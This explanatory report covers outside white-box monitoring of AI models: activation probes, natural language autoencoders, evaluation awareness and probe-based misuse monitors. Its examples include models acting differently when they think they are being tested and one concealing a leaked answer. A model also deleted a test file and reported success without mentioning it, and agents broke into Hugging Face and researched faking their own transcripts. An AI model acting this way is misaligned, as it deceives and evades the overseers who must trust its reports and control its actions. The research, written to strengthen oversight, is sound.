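# White-box access for outside AI monitoring companies: model security, confidentiality and independent oversight

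## What white-box access means and who can grant it

White-box access to an AI model is the ability to inspect its internal numbers, or run computations on them, rather than only send it text and read its replies. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, computes a great many intermediate numbers to produce each word. Researchers can read some of those numbers for signs of what the model is doing, and a few companies now sell that skill. One of them, Goodfire, reported in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) that it had built probes for reward hacking, which means cheating on a task's scoring instead of doing the task. A probe is a small classifier that detects one thing from a model's internal numbers.

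White-box monitoring requires access to a model's internals. For most leading commercial models, only the developer has that access, and developers have reasons to keep outsiders away. Anyone who copied the weights, the model's permanent numbers, would have the model. The activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it runs, come from customers' private text.

### One action, from prompt to log

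In *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), Tatsat and Shater of the bank Barclays studied AI agents, which are language models that can call outside tools such as a market-data service. In one conversation they traced, a user asks for Tesla's income statement, and the agent must either answer from what it already has or fetch the figures.

The software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), layer ℓ adds two contributions to the running vector at each position:

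$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector at "statement" can reflect the word "Tesla". The feed-forward term transforms the information already at that position. The vectors $h_\ell$ and other intermediate values inside each layer are the activations. They are temporary and specific to this text. The matrices that produce them are the weights, which were fixed during training and stay the same for every user and request.

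After the last layer, $L$, the model turns the final vector into a probability for each token that could come next:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L)\big)$$

Layer normalization (LN) rescales the vector. Another weight matrix, $W_U$, converts it into one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

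A model writes text one token at a time. Many current models first write a chain of thought, the reasoning that comes before an answer or action. The model then writes a tool call, a structured line that names the tool and what to look up. Ordinary software outside the model carries out the call, returns the result as more text, and writes an entry in a log. The log entry appears only after the action has happened, which hardly matters for fetching an income statement but matters a good deal for placing a trade. Tatsat and Shater therefore read the activations just before the action, averaged over the last 32 tokens. Their probe used these activations to estimate the probability that the agent needed a tool, which was 0.88 for the Tesla request and 0.20 for the follow-up turn, which called for no new data.

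Ordinary use of a model never computes gradients. A gradient measures how much an output would change if some other number changed slightly. Computing it requires running the calculation backwards through the model, using both weights and activations. Ferrando and colleagues describe the gradient with respect to the prompt as the model's sensitivity to each part of it, or roughly how much the word "Tesla" mattered to what came next. Developers use gradients with respect to the weights in training, to work out how to adjust the model.

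### Black, grey and white boxes

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) borrowed the terms black-, grey- and white-box from software testing in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, and later papers on outside testing build on their definitions. Black-box access means only sending inputs and seeing outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as output probabilities or raw reasoning. White-box access includes the weights, activations and gradients. The paper also coined the term "outside-the-box" access for information about how the developer made and tested the model, including source code, training data and internal test results. An outsider can have extensive outside-the-box access without any access to the model, or the reverse.

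For the Tesla request, the levels work out like this:

| What exists | When | Access needed to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Before the request, and unchanged by it | White-box |
| Activations | While the model processes each token | White-box |
| Gradients | Only if someone runs the backward calculation | White-box |
| Output probabilities | Just before each new token | Grey-box |
| Raw chain of thought | Before the tool call | Grey-box |
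| Tool call and answer | At the end | Black-box |
| Logs | After the action | Depends on who runs the agent's software |

Papers differ on where the boundaries in the table fall. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts the chain of thought as grey-box information, while *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts it as black-box. The second paper also classes a limited view of activations as grey-box and reserves white-box for full access. The parties to a contract that promises "grey-box access" could therefore understand the term quite differently. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, does not specify what that means in practice.

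"Access to the weights" is even more ambiguous, because it can mean seeing the weights, computing on them or copying them. Every customer who types a prompt runs a computation on the weights without seeing them. A white-box user can also choose the computation and look at intermediate results. Seeing some of the weights is different from having the whole model, and Casper and colleagues judge that showing an auditor a small subset would be unlikely to pose significant security risks. Developers mainly fear copying, because a full copy can be run anywhere.

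Casper and colleagues argue that hiding a model's weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent copying. They give the example of an interface that returns weights multiplied by the activations that feed into them. Anyone who also knows the activations may be able to calculate the weights, even though the output doesn't show them directly.

Their strict definition of white-box access includes the ability to copy the model. They call an arrangement that lets someone run any computation but take nothing away "de facto white-box", and class it as a very light grey. Monitoring needs a broader definition, because a probe needs activations but not a private copy of the model. Under that definition, anyone who can inspect or compute on the model's internals has white-box access, even if they cannot copy them.

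### Who holds the weights, and who else is involved

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but a closed-weight model is available only through its developer or the developer's partners. A company may develop both kinds. The Barclays researchers worked on two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B from OpenAI and Gemma 3 27B from Google, though both firms keep the weights of their strongest models to themselves.

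A model's activations depend on both its weights and the input text, so someone who has only the text cannot compute them. Running the same text through another model produces that model's activations instead. An outside monitor can therefore get a closed-weight model's activations only if whoever holds the weights shares the weights or runs the computation and passes on the results. A government could require access by law, but the holder would still have to provide it.

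The holder is usually the developer, the company that trained the model. It may also be a cloud or inference host, a company that runs trained models on its own machines. A host that runs a closed model has the weights in its data centre but can share only what its contract with the developer allows. The business customer builds a product or an agent on top of the model and answers to its own clients and regulators when something goes wrong.

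A vendor sells monitoring tools or services to developers or business customers. An assessor examines a model or a developer and reports a judgement. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research describes a typical assessment, in which six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. An organisation can be both a vendor and an assessor. The research group Transluce, another of OpenAI's assessors, also makes Docent, a tool for analysing how AI agents behave.

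Governments test models too. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems in models before release, and that developers then fixed them. The public bears much of the risk but has almost no evidence beyond the products themselves and what the other parties publish.

### Monitors, evaluations and audits

A monitor watches a model in use and raises an alarm or blocks an action. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes OpenAI's monitor for its own internal traffic. The bottom layer consists of activation probes, followed by a model that reviews what the system flags, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and, finally, human responders.

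An evaluation is a test in which somebody picks the inputs, runs the model on them, scores the results and then stops. An audit is a judgement against a standard. In the definition that Brundage and colleagues use, a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the standard. They use "assessment" more loosely, for any work that measures a system, checks a claim about it, or both. An assessment can also examine something other than a model. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an assessment of how well OpenAI's own set of alignment evaluations captures behaviour such as deception. Brundage and colleagues use "continuous monitoring" to mean watching for changes that would make an old audit out of date, which is different from watching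 a model's actions and stopping the bad ones.

An evaluator needs the model only for a limited time and can make up the inputs. Charnock and colleagues report that the EU code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and they found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Much of an auditor's work concerns documents and people. A monitor that reads activations needs more from a developer than anyone else on the list, because it needs access to real traffic, including customers' text, for as long as the model is in use.

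### Three cases

A bank that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines holds the weights, so it already has white-box access and can extend it to anyone it chooses. Tatsat and Shater worked this way and needed nothing further from OpenAI or Google, though they built their own probe and tested it on public datasets instead of clients' requests. If the bank buys a probe from a vendor, it can run the probe in-house, which keeps its traffic private but gives the bank the vendor's product. Or it can send the activations to the vendor, which exposes numbers computed from its clients' text. Tatsat and Shater warn that the internal features their probes rely on may drift from one version of a model to another, so if the bank has trained the model further on its own data, the vendor might need that private version to make the probe work.

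Now suppose the bank uses a closed model through its developer's interface. One of the two Barclays researchers writes in a LessWrong forum post, *rogue ai agents is surface level monitoring enough*, that such a customer can see outputs, tool calls and logs but generally not activations, and so has to trust the provider with that layer. The bank can still hire a vendor, but it can't grant access it lacks, so the vendor will see only what the bank sees, perhaps with output probabilities added if the developer's interface returns them. Only the developer can run a probe on this model or let someone else run one, perhaps through an interface that returns internal signals but withholds the weights.

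In the third case, a vendor's staff work inside the developer. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of four outside bodies in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This is white-box access in the broad sense, and the vendor does not need to take away a copy of the weights.

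Working in the developer's office does not by itself give outsiders white-box access. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were running a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, then spent six days on site investigating. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and could not send prompts to the main model involved, which OpenAI told them its own researchers could not use either. They therefore had less than black-box access to that model. The developer decides how much access an insider gets, and it can grant less than it first offered. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot that followed appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;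 researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Independent monitoring of a closed model requires the consent of its developer, which has both legitimate and self-interested reasons to refuse. To catch problems the developer has missed or chosen not to disclose, an outside monitor needs deep access to the model's internals for as long as the model is in use. But some of the data it receives may help a thief reconstruct the weights, and the activations are computed from the text of customers who never agreed to share it with another firm. The developer can protect the weights and customers' text by limiting what the monitor sees, but this also gives the developer control over what the monitor can find.

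## The argument that outsiders need to see inside the model

The case for giving outsiders access to a closed model's internals, despite the risks to the weights and to customers' text, has four steps:

1. A model's answers and chain of thought can leave out things that matter for safety.
2. The model's activations hold some of what the text leaves out.
3. An assessor who has less access than the developer reaches a weaker judgement.
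4. Outsiders who are supposed to check the developer therefore need access to internals.

Casper and colleagues gave the first full statement of this case in 2024. As far as the public knew, outside audits of closed models then relied on prompts, replies and a little documentation. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so a tester who sees only replies can find failures but can't rule them out. A model's explanations of its own decisions often don't match the computation behind them. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

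An assessor with access to a model's internals can run more kinds of tests. They can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, which usually works better than guessing. They can fine-tune the model, giving it a short round of extra training, which can bring back dangerous abilities that the developer thought it had removed. They can also look for a concept directly in the activations. Casper and colleagues give the example of checking whether a model tailors its answers to the user's politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence of even-handedness than a set of sample conversations.

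That example looks less promising now, because models do represent many of their users' traits, whether or not they act on them. Nobody has yet used a leading model's internals to rule out a serious failure. Researchers have confirmed a narrower claim, that activations can reveal things the model's text omits. Most of the evidence concerns models that recognise when someone is testing them.

### Models that recognise a test

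Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use and to behave differently in each. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy paper that Apollo Research wrote with the auditing institute AVERI, gives this as the main reason for access. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass the test, but the result will be little evidence of how it behaves for customers.

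Apollo's first piece of evidence comes from a joint project with OpenAI on o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. The researchers measured how often o3 took covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information, and then edited its chain of thought. When they removed reasoning about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The starting rates differ, presumably because researchers can only remove such reasoning from transcripts that contain it. In both cases, o3 took covert actions less often when its chain of thought included reasoning about being tested, though insertion had about half the effect of removal.

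The o3 result is good evidence that awareness of testing changes behaviour. It is weaker evidence for white-box access, because the experiment required an editable chain of thought but no access to activations. Apollo says only that standard black-box access would not have been enough. A developer could therefore accept the result and offer outsiders only an interface for reading and editing raw reasoning. Advocates of white-box access can reply that this method works only when the model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested, because otherwise researchers have nothing to remove.

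Anthropic looked for signs that its model Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but didn't write so. The system card, the technical report that accompanied the model, describes automated audits that placed the model in invented scenarios. The researchers discarded transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned testing. At the start of each of the model's turns, a tool called an activation verbalizer translated one activation into a few lines of text. An AI grader then checked those lines, and separately the model's own words, for signs that the model thought the situation was a test.

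| Sign of awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous | 9.4% |
| In the activations only | 6.5% |
| In the model's text only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

An assessor who had only the text would have found awareness of being tested in 1.1% of turns, while Anthropic found it in 7.6%. For comparison, Anthropic applied the same method to about 2,700 turns from its staff's ordinary coding sessions. Seven of those turns, or 0.3%, showed signs of awareness in the activations and none did in the text, so the method was not flagging awareness indiscriminately.

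The table also shows that the verbalizer gave no clear sign of test awareness in nearly three-quarters of the turns where the model openly wrote about being tested. Someone who relied on internals alone would have missed most of the awareness that the model put in writing. The verbalizer may have missed it because it read a single activation, just before the reply began, and so would not catch a suspicion that arose later.

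Apollo attributes the 6.5% to probes and a verbalizer together, but according to the system card, the classification came from the verbalizer. Anthropic also built a probe for the same purpose, but found it somewhat noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results. The two sometimes flagged the same transcript, which made the researchers more confident about those cases. The difference matters for this market because companies such as Goodfire have built probes for monitoring.

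Anthropic also tested whether the awareness affected behaviour. Working on an earlier version of the model, the researchers recorded activations for paired prompts, one describing an agent that recognises a test and one describing an agent that doesn't. They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction, then pushed the model's activations away from that direction during the audits, a technique called steering. They did the same for sensitivity to monitoring and for behaving differently when observed.

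Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with users who wanted to misuse it. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less often than two earlier Claude models did without it. Awareness had therefore made the audit results look somewhat better than they should have, but the experiment did not show that the model was dangerous. Anthropic again reported significant rates of awareness in a later model, Mythos 5, which did not always put that awareness into words.

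### Turning activations into sentences

The verbalizer is one half of a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built NLAs at Anthropic and describe how in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Each NLA consists of two language models, both copied from the model under study. The verbalizer writes a short description of a single activation vector, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. If it succeeds, the description must have carried much of the information in the original vector.

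To train an NLA, the researchers ran ordinary text through the model and recorded the vector $h_\ell$ at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through. A fresh copy of the model produces nonsense when given such a vector in place of a word, so they had another Claude model summarise each piece of text. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the vector, and the reconstructor to produce the vector from the summary.

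After this warm-up they dropped the summaries and trained the two models together. The verbalizer (AV) writes a description $z$, the reconstructor (AR) turns it back into a vector, and training reduces the average squared distance between that vector and the original:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h_\ell}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{AV}(h_\ell)}\left[\lVert h_\ell - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

The reconstructor learns by regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. After training, the NLAs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

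The formula doesn't require a description to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle have developed a private code. To check for one, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that it relied mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were related to what the model did next. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet about a carrot, and the NLA's description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house".

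Nobody can directly check whether a model took a conversation for a test, so the team changed conditions that should affect whether it did. They compared tests with real use, steered the model towards and away from awareness of being tested, and rewrote test prompts to make them more realistic. For each transcript, they read the NLA's descriptions at 50 random points in the model's responses and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any description referred to an evaluation.

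The NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model's own text never mentioned a test. It flagged 4% of internal coding transcripts, all of them conversations about designing evaluations. Steering moved the measure in the expected direction. More realistic prompts lowered it or left it unchanged, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

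Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the NLA flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding. It flagged 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and under 1% of real conversations on Claude's website.

One hit in 50 is a loose criterion, so these percentages can be used to compare conditions but not to estimate how often the model suspected a test. Some of the awareness may also be harmless. On SWE-bench Verified, the descriptions sometimes named the benchmark, which shows that the model had recognised familiar problems, but not that it was behaving better because it thought it was being tested.

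*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) supports the basic finding with simpler tools, in 35 open-weight models. The best probes for telling test contexts from deployment contexts scored up to 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes usually worked best slightly before the middle of the network, so an interface that returned only output probabilities, which come from the last layer, might miss much of the signal. Changing the models' behaviour took strong steering across several layers, so a signal that a probe can read does not necessarily drive what the model does.

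### How much the written reasoning still shows

Chain-of-thought monitoring is the obvious alternative to reading activations, and it often works. The Mythos Preview system card describes a session in which an earlier version of the model accidentally saw the answer to a task it was supposed to work out. It submitted that answer and widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion. Anyone with access to the raw chain of thought could have caught this, because the model wrote there that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

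Other cases are harder to understand from the text alone. During training, Anthropic told Mythos Preview to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file, arguing in writing that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The text never referred to grading, but the NLA's descriptions did on about a tenth of the tokens, and some described worry about a penalty for deleting tests. An ordinary log would have shown the deletion, while the activations added a possible motive. Anthropic did not test whether the concern about grading caused the deletion.

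*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended monitoring models' written reasoning alongside other methods, but warned that this misses some misbehaviour and might not remain useful. More recent evidence supports the warning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what their written reasoning reveals. Better pretraining improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could improve the second. The researchers call these measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

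The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has seen the same trend in its own pre-release testing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which it published in December 2026, reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

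Activations may not be able to replace existing oversight methods if those methods weaken. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May, draws on interviews with 25 experts. It concludes that existing methods largely work well on today's systems, but that newer ones are too immature to make up for what might be lost. It also warns that internal representations may not remain interpretable to people as models change.

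The break-in at Hugging Face supports both sides. Henry quotes METR's finding that the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. METR found small-scale faking in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out having missed more skilful attempts. Investigators who depend on text can be misled if the agents can rewrite it. But Henry also quotes OpenAI's statement that its existing chain-of-thought monitor, which needs no access to activations, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running.

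### What an auditor gains from access

The o3 and Mythos Preview results show that deeper access reveals more, but they don't directly measure whether it leads an auditor to a better conclusion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closer to measuring this in an experiment with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The model exploited known quirks of the system that scored its answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and concealed that it was doing so. An AI agent had to investigate the model and find the motive behind its odd habits.

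Without the training data, agents with an NLA found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading internals. Both conditions used the same auditor and the same target, so this is fairly direct evidence that a judgement made with less access is weaker. But the agents with NLAs still failed at least 85% of the time on a model with a planted flaw, which shows that a judgement can remain weak even with good access.

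Access to the training documents was more useful. Agents that could search the text from the first stage of training often found the motive almost immediately, and the NLA gave them no further help. Casper and colleagues had argued for this kind of "outside-the-box" access alongside white-box access. An outsider who has to choose might do better to ask for the training data, although it may not contain such convenient documents when the flaw is real.

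Outsiders can sometimes test a closed model without access to its internals. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients on an open-weight model to develop prompts, then trying those prompts on the closed models. Such attacks can transfer because a prompt is just text. But a researcher can't measure the rate of unspoken awareness in one version of Claude by studying a different model.

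### Why outsiders, if developers can look for themselves?

Anthropic's staff found the unspoken awareness in Mythos Preview, built the NLAs and published the results, including unflattering ones. A sceptic could conclude that white-box access is valuable and that the people who already have it are using it well. Apollo recommends that outside evaluators get the same depth of access as a developer's own evaluators, but it has an interest in the outcome because it tests models for the leading developers.

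Supporters of outside access mainly reply that readers otherwise have to take the developer's results on trust. In the Mythos Preview audit, Anthropic decided which transcripts to discard, how to instruct the grader and how to count the 9.4% of turns that were ambiguous. Counting all of those turns as aware would have raised the total from 7.6% to 17.0%. Anthropic's choices may well have been sensible, but someone without access to the activations can't try different ones.

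Outsiders using a public interface may be unable to reproduce even a model's behaviour. In one experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 received instructions that rewarded even numbers, and a user then asked it for a random odd number. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They report that this result does not seem to reproduce through the public interface, perhaps because it depends on small details of how the model runs. With only that access, an outside scientist could not confirm what the model did, let alone the explanation drawn from its activations.

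The o3 experiment partly answers the sceptic, since an outside organisation took part and needed more than a customer's access. But OpenAI had to consent to the project. The argument for outsiders therefore depends less on whether they are better at reading activations than on whether anyone should accept a developer's safety claims without a check. If a check is necessary, the outsider must be able to choose a test and have it run on the real model. This doesn't require holding the weights, but it may require more than a stream of activations. For example, an NLA starts as two copies of the model, so an outsider who received only activations could not build one the way Anthropic did.

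### When the signal misleads

An outsider with full access could still draw the wrong conclusion. NLAs often invent details, such as quotations that aren't in the conversation. Readers can catch these mistakes by checking the text, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning that way. The verbalizer is itself a language model, and it may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens. They tested this only on claims about the input text.

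A correctly identified signal can also have an unexpected effect. Anthropic found a feature (a recurring pattern in the activations) in Mythos Preview that corresponded to unsafe and risky code. When researchers strengthened it in a session where the model had been searching for login credentials, the model searched less, often because it stopped and refused. The researchers think the feature represents both the forbidden act and the fact that it is bad. An auditor who took a strong reading as a sign of imminent wrongdoing could have been wrong, because the model might have been about to refuse.

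Defenders of white-box access reply that nobody should act on a single reading. Anthropic used NLAs mainly to suggest explanations, which it then tested in other ways. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. Once they had found that data, their conclusion no longer depended on the NLA being right. The risk of misreading is also a reason to let a second group examine the evidence, if it has enough access to run its own checks.

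This reply works better for an investigation, where researchers have days to follow up a suspicion, than for a monitor that must decide whether to block an action. The evidence from evaluation awareness also applies less to monitors, because they watch real use, where Mythos Preview showed almost no sign of suspecting it was being tested. The case for an outside monitor rests more on harmful plans that a model carries out without writing them down.

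NLAs take too much compute to search for such plans at scale. They generate about 500 tokens to describe each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to use them on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Working monitors use probes, which take little enough compute to run all the time, but in Anthropic's audit the probe was the noisier of the two tools.

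## How monitors that read activations work, and how well

The probe in a working monitor does a very small calculation, multiplying a token's activation vector by a list of fixed numbers and adding up the results. Developers published strong evidence in 2026 that such probes help catch people who misuse a model. There is less evidence that they can catch a model that misbehaves without being asked to.

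### Fitting a probe

Suppose a developer wants to detect requests for help with a cyberattack. Its staff collect example texts and label each one 1 if it is such a request and 0 if it isn't. Some of the harmless examples should look suspicious, such as a student's question about a famous data breach. Otherwise the probe may learn to detect any mention of security.

They then run every example through the model and record the activation vector $h_t$ for each token $t$ at a chosen layer, which requires white-box access. With the largest models, this step also takes serious engineering, as Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains for a model with a trillion parameters, and it produces enough data to raise further security questions.

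The probe gives each token a score between 0 and 1:

$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_t + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The list $w$ holds one coefficient for each number in the vector, and the constant $b$ shifts every score up or down. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the raw score $z$ into something like a probability: 2 becomes 0.88, 0 becomes 0.5 and −2 becomes 0.12. To choose $w$ and $b$, a computer minimises a quantity called cross-entropy over the labelled examples:

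$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of example $i$ and $p_i$ is the probe's score for it. A harmless example that scores 0.6 adds 0.9 to the total, and one that scores 0.99 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes have the most influence. The model's own weights don't change. The vector $w$ is a direction in activation space, and the raw score measures how far an activation extends in that direction.

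Two papers from January 2026 describe probes that developers built for their own commercial models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) looked for cyberattack requests using one layer from the middle of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They joined the vectors from every layer into one long vector, and found that probes using fewer layers let more harmful exchanges through.

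Cunningham and colleagues also calculated that, for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

### From token scores to one decision

A long conversation produces thousands of token scores, which the monitor has to turn into a single decision. It can average them and raise an alarm if the average passes a threshold, but this fails on long texts because a few suspicious tokens barely change the average. A hundred suspicious tokens among 900,000, for example, carry about 0.01% of the weight. Kramár and colleagues tested an averaging probe on prompts that placed a harmful request alongside hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code, and it missed 99% of them.

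Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but a longer text gives harmless tokens more chances to score high by accident. A probe that used the highest value of a running average missed under 2% of the long attacks, but it also flagged 14% of harmless long coding prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

As a compromise, Google's researchers chose a probe that first passes the activations through a small neural network, so it is not strictly linear. The probe then takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts, although the researchers had trained it only on short texts. Training a probe directly on long texts gave similar results but cost 22 times as much, because the recorded activations did not fit in the memory of Google's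 chips.

Anthropic's monitor has to be able to stop an answer partway through, which makes the labels a problem. Each label covers a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange can open with a harmless paragraph. If the same paragraph also opens a harmless exchange, ordinary fitting pushes its score towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens, which gives $\bar z_t$, and weighted each position's contribution to the cross-entropy by

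$$\omega_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

Positions with high raw scores count far more than positions with low ones, so in a harmful exchange the probe can score the opening paragraph as harmless with little penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting gives a large penalty for a single confident false alarm, which suits a monitor that would cut off the answer at that point. The averaging and the weighting each reduced the number of harmful exchanges that got through, and using both reduced it most.

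Somebody also has to set the probe's alarm threshold, which requires deciding which mistakes matter most. Google counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a missed attack and 25 times as bad as a false alarm on a harmless security question. A bank or a regulator might weigh these mistakes differently, and the same probe would then flag different prompts.

### Probes against language models

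The usual alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads and judges the conversation. Kramár and colleagues compared several probes with Gemini models instructed to detect cyberattack requests. All the test sets differed in some way from the data used to train the probes.

| Test set and type of error | Averaging linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
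| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Harmless long coding prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Weighted error over all test sets | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model. The researchers describe its performance as better than language models' in one place and comparable in another. "Comparable" fits the table better, since Flash had the lower weighted error and the figures have wide uncertainty. The probe is most clearly weak on conversations that turn harmful over several messages, where it missed about twice as many attacks as Flash.

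*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), an earlier paper, found a larger saving on a different task. Its probes did about as well as medium-sized language models at spotting conversations that could lead to serious harm, with about a millionth of the compute. Such ratios depend heavily on the size of the language model in the comparison, and they all leave out the compute needed to run the monitored model, which the developer runs anyway. An outsider who had to rerun the model to get its activations would lose most of the saving.

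Google also used AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and improves programs, to search for better probes. It found a design about as good as the selected one. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) notes that the search sometimes gamed the error measure.

### Cascades

A developer doesn't have to choose between the two kinds of monitor. In a cascade, a probe screens everything and a language model reviews only a small part of the traffic. Google's version uses two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$:

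$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & \text{if } p \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask the language model} & \text{if } \tau_1 < p < \tau_2 \\ \text{flag} & \text{if } p \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

The probe decides the clear cases alone. When the researchers sent the most doubtful 8% of test queries to Flash, the combined system had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade could also beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The 8% comes from a test collection with many attacks, so the share in live traffic could be quite different. Google has since put probes for cyber misuse into its public Gemini products, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed that work.

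Anthropic has published figures from real traffic. Its probe scores every exchange as Claude writes, and sends those above a threshold to a separate classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this purpose. The final raw score combines both:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

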